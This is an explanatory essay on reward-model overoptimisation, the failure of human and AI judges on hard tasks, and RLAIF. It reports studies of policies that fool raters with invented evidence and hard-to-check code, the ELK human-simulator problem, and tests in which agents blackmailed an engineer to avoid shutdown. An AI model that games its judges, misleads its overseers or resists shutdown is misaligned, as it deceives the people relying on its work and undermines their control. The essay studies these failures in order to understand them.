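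The results support diminishing returns more clearly than they support the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about as well. The theory also assumes that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. Taken literally, it would predict no improvement on the test set, where all the prompts and answers were new. Real reward models generalise, and the theory doesn't explain why their gains should follow the same curve. The researchers tested neither human preferences nor actual policy training, so the rule for setting the KL budget is still a hypothesis about RLHF in practice.

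### What reduces overoptimisation

Most proposed remedies are meant to make the reward model harder to exploit. Several reward models can be trained on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and their scores combined. Averaging the scores reduces errors that only one model makes. A more cautious method uses the lowest score for each answer, or subtracts points when the scores differ, so an answer needs a high score from every model. Training several full models takes a lot of compute, but a single network can produce several scores from separate output layers, or "heads".

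| Remedy | Measured effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Same as stopping early in the tests by Gao and colleagues |
| Average of several reward models | Almost always better than one, but best-of-n still overoptimised when 25% of labels were wrong (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023)) |
| Lowest score, or a deduction for disagreement | No overoptimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers; reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it (same experiments) |
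| One reward model with three heads | About as good as three separate models, at lower cost (*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024)) |
| Correcting DPO for answer length | Changed when quality peaked but did not prevent the fall, and may have made it worse (Rafailov and colleagues) |

The KL penalty thus seems more useful with cautious scoring than alone. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, since no error could be arbitrarily large. But as Kwa and colleagues point out, a cap can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

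Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues had to do for Pong. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, would raise the final true reward by b × d × log k. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, splitting the distance of 2.7 into two rounds would raise the true reward from 1.36 to 2.30. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during training with information from the policy's internal activations. In a small sample, these activations looked noticeably different for overoptimised answers.

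Ensembles have a more basic weakness that tests with a gold model cannot reveal. Reward models trained on the same raters' choices will probably all learn the biases those raters share, so their scores for a flattering answer will not differ enough to trigger a deduction.

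## Why human judgement is a worse guide on hard tasks

On hard tasks, raters may approve a wrong answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. More comparisons and better reward models don't fix this, because they bring a policy closer to what raters approve.

### What makes a task hard

A task is hard if the available rater cannot reliably judge its output in the time and with the information given. The same task can therefore be hard for one rater and easy for another. A contractor with one minute may be unable to judge a chatbot's advice about the café plan, while an accountant with an hour and a spreadsheet would find the problem in the sixth month without much trouble.

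Judging a task can be easy even when doing it is difficult. Finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Other tasks are harder to judge than to do. An analyst can write a recommendation to buy a company's shares in a minute, but it may take ten years to judge whether the advice was good. Hard tasks also differ from cases of hidden information, because the rater may have the evidence, such as a long report or 200 lines of code, but lack the time or skill to work through it.

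In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) reduced the problem of supervising AI models to answering a yes-or-no question that has an answer nobody can look up, such as whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. He thought hired raters could still answer most such questions in 2024 but eventually would not be able to.

Hard tasks are awkward to study because researchers must know the right answer to show that raters are wrong. They therefore choose tasks with known answers and make them hard by limiting the raters' time or tools. They have to extrapolate from these results to tasks that nobody can check.

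### The argument and its premises

The argument that human feedback gets worse on hard tasks has three premises: training rewards the outputs that raters approve, approval is a less reliable sign of correctness on hard tasks, and training finds outputs that are approved but wrong. If all three are true, training can make a model more convincing without making it right more often.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 60%. After further training, approval rises to 70%. The model may have become more accurate, with two thirds of its answers now correct. Or its accuracy may be unchanged, but its wrong answers have become persuasive enough that raters approve half of them. Before the training, 25% of approved answers were wrong. That share falls to 14% in the first case and rises to 36% in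 the second, but a developer who sees only approval can't tell which has happened.

If c is the share of correct answers, and raters approve a fraction a of the correct ones and w of the wrong ones, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × w

Suppose a share c of answers is correct, and raters approve correct answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate w. Raising accuracy by one point then raises approval by a − w points, which is small when raters can barely tell right from wrong. Raising w by one point raises approval by 1 − c points, which is large when most answers are wrong. The table compares three invented tasks.

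| Task | Correct answers (c) | Approval of correct answers (a) | Approval of wrong answers (w) | Approval gained if c rises 10 points | Approval gained if w rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 5% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Middling | 50% | 90% | 30% | 6 points | 5 points |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 50% | 1 point | 8 points |

On the easy task, a small increase in accuracy raises the reward nine times as much as an equal increase in the persuasiveness of wrong answers. On the hard task, the increase in persuasiveness raises the reward eight times as much as the increase in accuracy. The formula doesn't account for how difficult each change is to learn, but accuracy is usually difficult to improve on tasks where most answers are wrong.

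The first premise is only roughly true, because the reward model stands between the raters and the policy. Many of a reward model's errors are ones that no person would make. If the policy exploits those, it produces repetitive or garbled text that people reject immediately. To mislead people, the policy has to exploit weaknesses that the reward model learned from the raters. This is harder to do by accident but more harmful, since a developer who reads a few samples to check progress is as easy to mislead as a rater.

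The second premise follows from the definition of a hard task, but training cannot always exploit raters' errors. If raters misjudged answers at random, regardless of content, no wrong answer would be more persuasive than any other, and a policy could raise its approval only by being right more often. The argument therefore holds only if errors depend on things the policy can change, such as confidence or apparent evidence. Reward models and crowdworkers sometimes preferred well-written falsehoods to corrections, which shows that some errors are of this kind.

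The third premise requires that training find persuasive wrong answers. Whether it does is an empirical question, and depends on whether it is easier for the policy to become right or to become convincing.

### Raters with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (7 billion parameters each) with reinforcement learning. Raters judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which.

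One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already established the correct answers.

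The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems that have an average of 34 automatic tests each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. On both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgements and saw each question only once.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of question, and the other had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, there were too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as strongly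 as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

Accuracy barely changed on either task, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
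| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Raters with three minutes were wrong about four times in ten before the training, and more often than not with the task-specific reward model. Approving a wrong program raises both approval and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers the error rate. On programming, both figures rose by almost the same amount, 14.3 and 14.4 points, so if accuracy had stayed the same, practically all of the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose much more than approval did, which implies that raters also rejected more of the correct answers.

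The raters put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people.

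The raters' comments help explain what changed with training. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became internally consistent. Wrong programs became more tangled and used fewer helper functions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. For one problem, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. But the later program passed every test the rater wrote, while the earlier one failed the first test.

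In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, using the known answers and the full set of tests. Accuracy improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the main runs. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Truncated stories

A re-examination of the code has since weakened the case that the study's results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that errors in the set-up produced much of the effect the study measured.

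On the question-answering task, the training software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer either. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could still earn more reward by arguing better for that option.

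They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could take in whole stories. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Truncation was less severe on the programming task, where it affected about a third of the problems. However, a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

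The forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may well have the same problem. They deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues respond that the original paper mentions neither feature and presents its methods as standard practice.

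The critique is narrower than the original study, as it reports retraining in only one of the three settings and does not repeat the test with human raters. The original finding that people approved more wrong answers still holds for the outputs they rated, but the critique undermines the inference that ordinary training would have produced such answers.

Together, the two studies show when the third premise holds. When the policy could not find the right answer and the judge could not check it, training could improve only the policy's persuasiveness. When both had the story, the policy became more accurate. Neither study tested the case that matters most for hard tasks, where the policy could get the answer right but the judge can't tell whether it has. The critique also did not replace the programming result, which is probably the stronger part of the original evidence because the policy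 received most of those problems in full.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In the Marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). This supports the idea that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, although misleading wording is not the same as a wrong answer.

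### The diamond and the camera

A policy can sometimes work out a right answer that its raters can't, but training it on human labels might not teach it to report what it has worked out. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to explain why.

An AI model controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted video and say whether the outcome seems good, and the model searches for actions whose predicted outcomes people would like. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. People would approve of the video because it shows a diamond on its pedestal.

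The predictor can predict that video correctly only if its calculations somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would often mislabel the complicated cases, so the developers train the reporter only on cases that people can follow from start to finish, including some clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope that it also answers truthfully on the rest.

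Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor recorded what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond among those points and report its location as a person would describe it, such as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and reports that.

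On the training cases, people's beliefs are true, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, and the labels give no basis for choosing between them. In the complicated theft, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is still there.

Any mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 10 of them wrong. The translator's answers differ from those 10 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces all 1,000. Training reduces mismatches with the labels, so it favours the simulator. If all 1,000 labels were correct, both reporters would match them equally well, and training would favour neither.

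Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer honestly, since the predictor has already computed what is going on and translating this may be the most natural way to answer. They do not claim that training will find the simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case, so one consistent example of failure is enough to rule a method out. For simplicity, they assume that the predictor and the people both use Bayes nets, diagrams of how the probability of one fact depends on others. They concede that real models are messier but doubt that this would make honest reporting easier to train.

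More cameras and more attentive people would help in practice. But a system that searches for the plans that look best would also be searching for plans that get past the extra cameras.

The same problem is more acute for the reward model in ordinary RLHF, because developers train it to predict what raters will choose. A reward model that simulates the raters is doing what its developers intended, so its scores are wrong wherever the raters' judgements are wrong.

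One could also try to tell from a model's internal activations whether its output is correct, without training it to answer questions. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, called probing. In an earlier study of a model trained to write flawed programs on a secret signal, probing ranked a bad output above a good one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods tested on models deliberately trained to mislead may not work on models that mislead as a side effect of training. Probing may also have had less to detect, because a small model that writes a wrong program may contain no representation of the error.

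### Checking is often easier than doing

Optimists about human feedback often argue that judging work takes less skill than producing it. Leike makes this claim about AI systems in general and about AI safety research in particular. If this is true, people could supervise a model somewhat more capable than themselves, and could go further with AI assistants that make checking easier.

The factors of 8,051 show that the claim is sometimes true, but one multiplication fully confirms that answer, and many tasks have no such check. For most work, people can easily confirm a fault once they have found it but can't easily confirm that there are none. One failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass any number of tests and still fail on the next input. The rater of a long report must look for errors without knowing whether there are any, and has to stop at some point.

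Optimisation makes this worse, because the policy's outputs stop being typical. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a program passed all four tests that the rater wrote, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. If the rater's tests had resembled a random sample from the benchmark, the program would have passed all four about 0.5% of the time. But people tend to write simple tests, and training had rewarded programs that passed them. A check that catches most ordinary errors may miss most of the errors that remain after training against a similar check.

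Work that is easier to check than to produce can still be hard to check. Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than discovering it, but when OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A contractor without that expertise could not judge those proofs. As models improve, their work becomes harder to check, while an unaided rater has no more skill or time than before.

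Checking therefore makes human feedback useful on harder tasks, though how much it helps varies by task. Critiques, debate and other aids are meant to extend human feedback to still harder tasks.

### Tests and proofs in place of judgement

Developers can avoid using human raters on tasks where a computer can check the result. The reward is 1 if the answer matches a known solution, the program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. A confident tone doesn't raise the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on a model's prediction of what a person would think. DeepSeek already rewards its models this way wherever it can.

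Mathematics provides an extreme example. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of its Astra model found on ten problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. The tokens used to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model. People then used the internal model to write up the arguments as papers, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

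A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to follow the argument to know that the conclusion holds. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. For example, a proof of a theorem about finite groups would not establish a claim about all groups. Comparing the two statements takes some expertise but is usually far easier than checking a long proof. The First Proof submissions, by contrast, needed experts to review the arguments themselves. Formal proof therefore made a hard task much easier to judge without making the mathematics simpler. It did not establish whether the ten problems were worth solving. OpenAI's support for their value is its statement that they interest mathematicians.

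Software tests give a much weaker guarantee than proofs. A program that fails on 20% of possible inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 64% of the time, but 34 such tests only 0.05% of the time. A program that fails on 2% of inputs will still pass all 34 about half the time. Adding more tests catches rarer faults, but only of the kinds the tests cover.

Both rewards in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues were automatic checks, so the experiment shows how much test coverage matters. When a program only had to pass the two simplest tests to earn the reward, accuracy barely changed and raters approved many more wrong programs, so a weak automatic check can lead to the same outcome as a hurried rater. When a program had to pass every test, accuracy improved and raters' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was right.

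No test exists for many of the judgements that developers most want to automate. No program can check whether a summary of a dispute is fair, for example, or whether advice about a failing café is good. In other cases a test exists but nobody should run it. Leike points out that one could find out whether an agent's plan harms people by carrying it out.

Rewarding only correct results can also make a model's work harder for people to follow. Leike describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge each solution to a primary-school mathematics problem. As the model was trained for correctness, its solutions improved, but people became less accurate at judging them. This matters because most useful work mixes parts that a computer can check with parts that it can't. A developer who relies on tests for the parts a computer can check may make the model's work on the rest harder to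 judge.

### Whether good behaviour carries over from easy tasks

People may not need to judge hard tasks at all, because a model that has learned to be honest and careful where raters can check may stay so where they can't. Leike mentions the extreme version of this plan, which is to collect plenty of ordinary human feedback and "hope for the best". Although he was sceptical, he thinks it deserves a proper test.

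Anthropic's experience with its Claude 4 models gives some evidence from a real product. In *Agentic misalignment*, the company tested models from several developers as agents in fictional situations, with tools such as email and a goal they could achieve only by doing harm. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later investigated the cause. Nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless had been ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people used mostly for chat. The paper concludes that this training left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about rogue machines.

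Two other possible explanations were that the safety training had itself encouraged the misbehaviour, or that training for other skills had. Misbehaviour declined during further reinforcement learning, which is evidence against both. Better examples and stories also reduced it without any change to the later stages of training.

Even training on very similar situations did not transfer well at first. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model had declined to do harm reduced its rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Choosing examples with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic uses in RLHF, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such situations. If so, the judgements it had learned from people carried over no better than the policy's behaviour.

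Other training carried over well. When the examples also explained why the harmful option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. A much smaller set of chat transcripts did equally well, although in these the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. The transcripts contained no tools and no threat to the model, but training on them improved behaviour in scenarios that had both. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises also helped a little, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

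A low score on the test scenarios could be misleading, too. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

So the objection is partly right. Good behaviour can carry over from simple conversations to quite different situations, but ordinary chat feedback did not achieve this by itself, and developers discovered the failure only by testing for it. They could test for it because blackmail is easy to recognise. The scenarios were unfamiliar to the model, but any contractor shown the blackmail could have marked it as wrong. If a model instead produced subtly flawed safety analyses, a developer might be unable to tell whether it failed 22% of the time or 1%. Experiments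 that train strong models on a weaker judge's labels, or only on easy examples, avoid this difficulty by using tasks whose answers the researchers already know.

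## Feedback from AI models in place of people

People are slow and expensive judges, and on hard tasks they are often wrong, so developers now have AI models do some of the judging. An AI judge reads a prompt with one or more answers and returns a choice or a score. Developers then use this output in training as they would use a person's judgment. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

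### What an AI judge approximates

Ordinary RLHF fits a reward to the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLAIF as substituting an AI model's preference for the person's. The person's choice was already an approximation to desired behaviour, and the AI model's choice approximates that choice, or the one a more careful person would have made. The model's choice draws on text that people wrote and often on earlier human feedback.

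An AI judge's rate of agreement with people is weak evidence that it is right. Suppose contractors answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time. The judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if it disagrees only where they are right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong.

### Constitutional AI

In the best-known early version, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles about harmful behaviour, which they called a constitution, and started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything.

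In the first stage, the model corrected its own answers. It answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. In the paper's example, the model first recommends an app, then says in its criticism that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and finally advises against getting into the wifi. The model made four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

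The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Large models did almost as well when asked to revise without criticising first. Anthropic still uses a step of this kind, and it made a large difference in Kutasov and colleagues' later experiments on Claude's misbehaviour.

In the second stage, the newly trained model produces two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model compares them using one principle, for example to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers scale the probabilities it gives to the two options so that they add up to 1, then train the reward model to match these probabilities rather than just the feedback model's choice.

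Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels worked less well when the model reasoned in writing before choosing, because it then gave almost all the probability to one option. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matched a label of 99% would score the two answers 4.6 points apart. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which allows a difference of at most 0.4 points.

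The final reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People still supplied the principles and more than 40% of the comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels of harm. The new policies almost never evaded a question and usually explained their objections. The comparison was not quite fair to the human labels, because the workers who supplied them had often rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the final policies were told to prefer an explained objection. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better statement of what the developers wanted. Too much training again led to overoptimisation, and the policies became harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

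*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback on three text-generation tasks. People preferred the resulting policies at similar rates. AI feedback improved the policy even when the AI judge was the same size as the policy, or was the same model that training started from. Using the judge's scores directly as rewards worked better than first training a reward model on its choices. These results helped establish RLAIF, but they come from old models and tasks that ordinary raters could judge. Because success was measured by human preference, the results also can't show whether AI feedback corrects mistakes that people make.

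### Rubrics and self-judgement

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves much to the judge's discretion. A rubric lists more specific criteria, often written for a single prompt. For the man with the café, the criteria might be that the answer names the month in which the cash runs out, does not call the plan sound, and suggests something he could still change. The judge marks each criterion, and training uses the total.

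*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys many ways to write rubrics. Some systems derive the criteria from an expert's answer, and others from the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Some use a program to check the items it can and leave the rest to the judge. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but training cannot reward a requirement that the rubric omits. If the café rubric has no item about the man's wife, an answer gets no credit for mentioning that half the savings are hers.

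A model can also judge its own outputs. In one method that Yang and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on pairs made from the best and worst. This can improve both its answers and its judging, but it can also make both worse. In a system called SPELL, a judge that learned only from its own majority votes eventually marked every answer correct. The developers limited this drift by checking the judge against fixed rules on questions with verifiable answers. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer programs, shows the judge only the task and screenshots, without the agent's claim of success. It also requires the judge to reach the same verdict every time it is asked.

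### The case for AI feedback

The most obvious advantage of AI feedback is cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes from earlier studies that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue for much less money. Judging still takes computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judges reasoned at length before scoring and used as many graphics chips as training the policy did. But they scored over a million answers in a full run of 1,200 steps, which would be impractical for people.

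An AI judge can also apply the same instructions to every answer without getting tired. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues applied different standards, whereas a single AI judge would apply one. But a consistent judge does more damage if its standard is wrong, because its errors are all in the same direction.

Bai and colleagues put more weight on openness. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise, whereas anyone can read 16 principles and object to one. They argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles, even if these stay implicit in the labels. Developers can also change a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone. When the policies became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some of the principles, and behaviour seemed to improve. However, the principles don't show how the judge applies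 them, and Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc. They thought a wider group of people should help write the principles for any released product.

An AI judge may also be more skilled than an ordinary rater. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert small faults into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and software. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts becomes one that deletes every account. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the intact answer in 97% to 99% of pairs, depending on the type of fault. The researchers also tried having people compare revised versions of such answers, but the task was too difficult because the answers were long and covered too many specialist subjects.

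### Position, length and resemblance

Yang and colleagues list three familiar biases of AI judges: favouring an answer because of its position, its length, or its resemblance to what the judge would write. Some of these biases matter more than others in training, because a policy can exploit a bias only if it controls the feature the judge favours.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the developer randomises the order, the judge is right 70% of the time and its errors favour neither answer. The policy can't raise its reward by controlling where its answer appears, so the bias behaves like random noise. Showing the judge every pair in both orders would also reveal the comparisons where its choice depends on the order.

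A policy controls the length of its answers, and *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct, which then misleads the policy in training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own judgements of its answers as feedback. In three of five runs, the judge came to accept many more wrong answers, and the share of answers that ran into the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. The share stayed much lower in the other two runs. A policy can also fool a judge without writing longer answers. When Zhou trained a Qwen model in a similar way, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter.

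Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias towards similar models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models to difficult questions from 14 fields, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how similar each model was to each judge on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks.

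Part of this correlation is legitimate, since capable judges resemble capable models, which deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

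### When judges share mistakes

A developer who distrusts one judge may add a second and keep only the labels both agree on. This helps less if the two judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items. If they err independently, both are right on 64% of items and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They agree on 68% of items, and 5.9% of those shared answers (4/68) are wrong. Now suppose that both are wrong on 15% of items. Each is wrong alone on another 5%, so both are right on 75%. They now agree on 90% of items, and 16.7% of those shared answers (15/90) are wrong.

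| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| Judges agree | 68% | 90% |
| Wrong when they agree | 5.9% | 16.7% |

The second pair agrees far more often than the first, but its agreed labels are almost three times as likely to be wrong, so a developer might mistake the higher agreement for a good sign. If the two judges in a pair shared every mistake, they would always agree and the second judge would add nothing.

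Goel and colleagues measure this kind of similarity as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. In the table, it is 68%, so the first pair has a similarity of 0 and the second (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.69. For questions with more than two options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also takes account of how confident each model is.

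They then applied the measure to 130 language models, divided into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, independent judges will become harder to find as people come to rely on them more. However, the models were openly available ones from before 2025, and the questions were multiple choice. Errors in the answer key could also account for some of the trend, since the best models would all be marked wrong on the same questions.

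### Training against an AI judge

Shared mistakes matter more after training, because the policy learns to produce the outputs that judges wrongly accept. Zhou measured this in his main experiment, which Yang and colleagues cite as a warning about models that judge themselves. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them without seeing the solutions. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, he compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers to 1,319 other problems.

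The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated. The problem therefore came from the judge's reward rather than the training method.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that had played no part in the training.

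| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

(The figures come from one of three runs, the one with the smallest effect on the combined judges.)

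After training, all three of the combined judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Using all three as the reward gave a worse result, raising the share of wrong answers that they all accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Zhou designed the experiment to make such a failure possible by preventing the policy from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because acceptance cannot exceed 100%. When he allowed step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on a related set of problems started at 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is therefore fairly small on routine tasks and grows on tasks where the policy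 is usually wrong.

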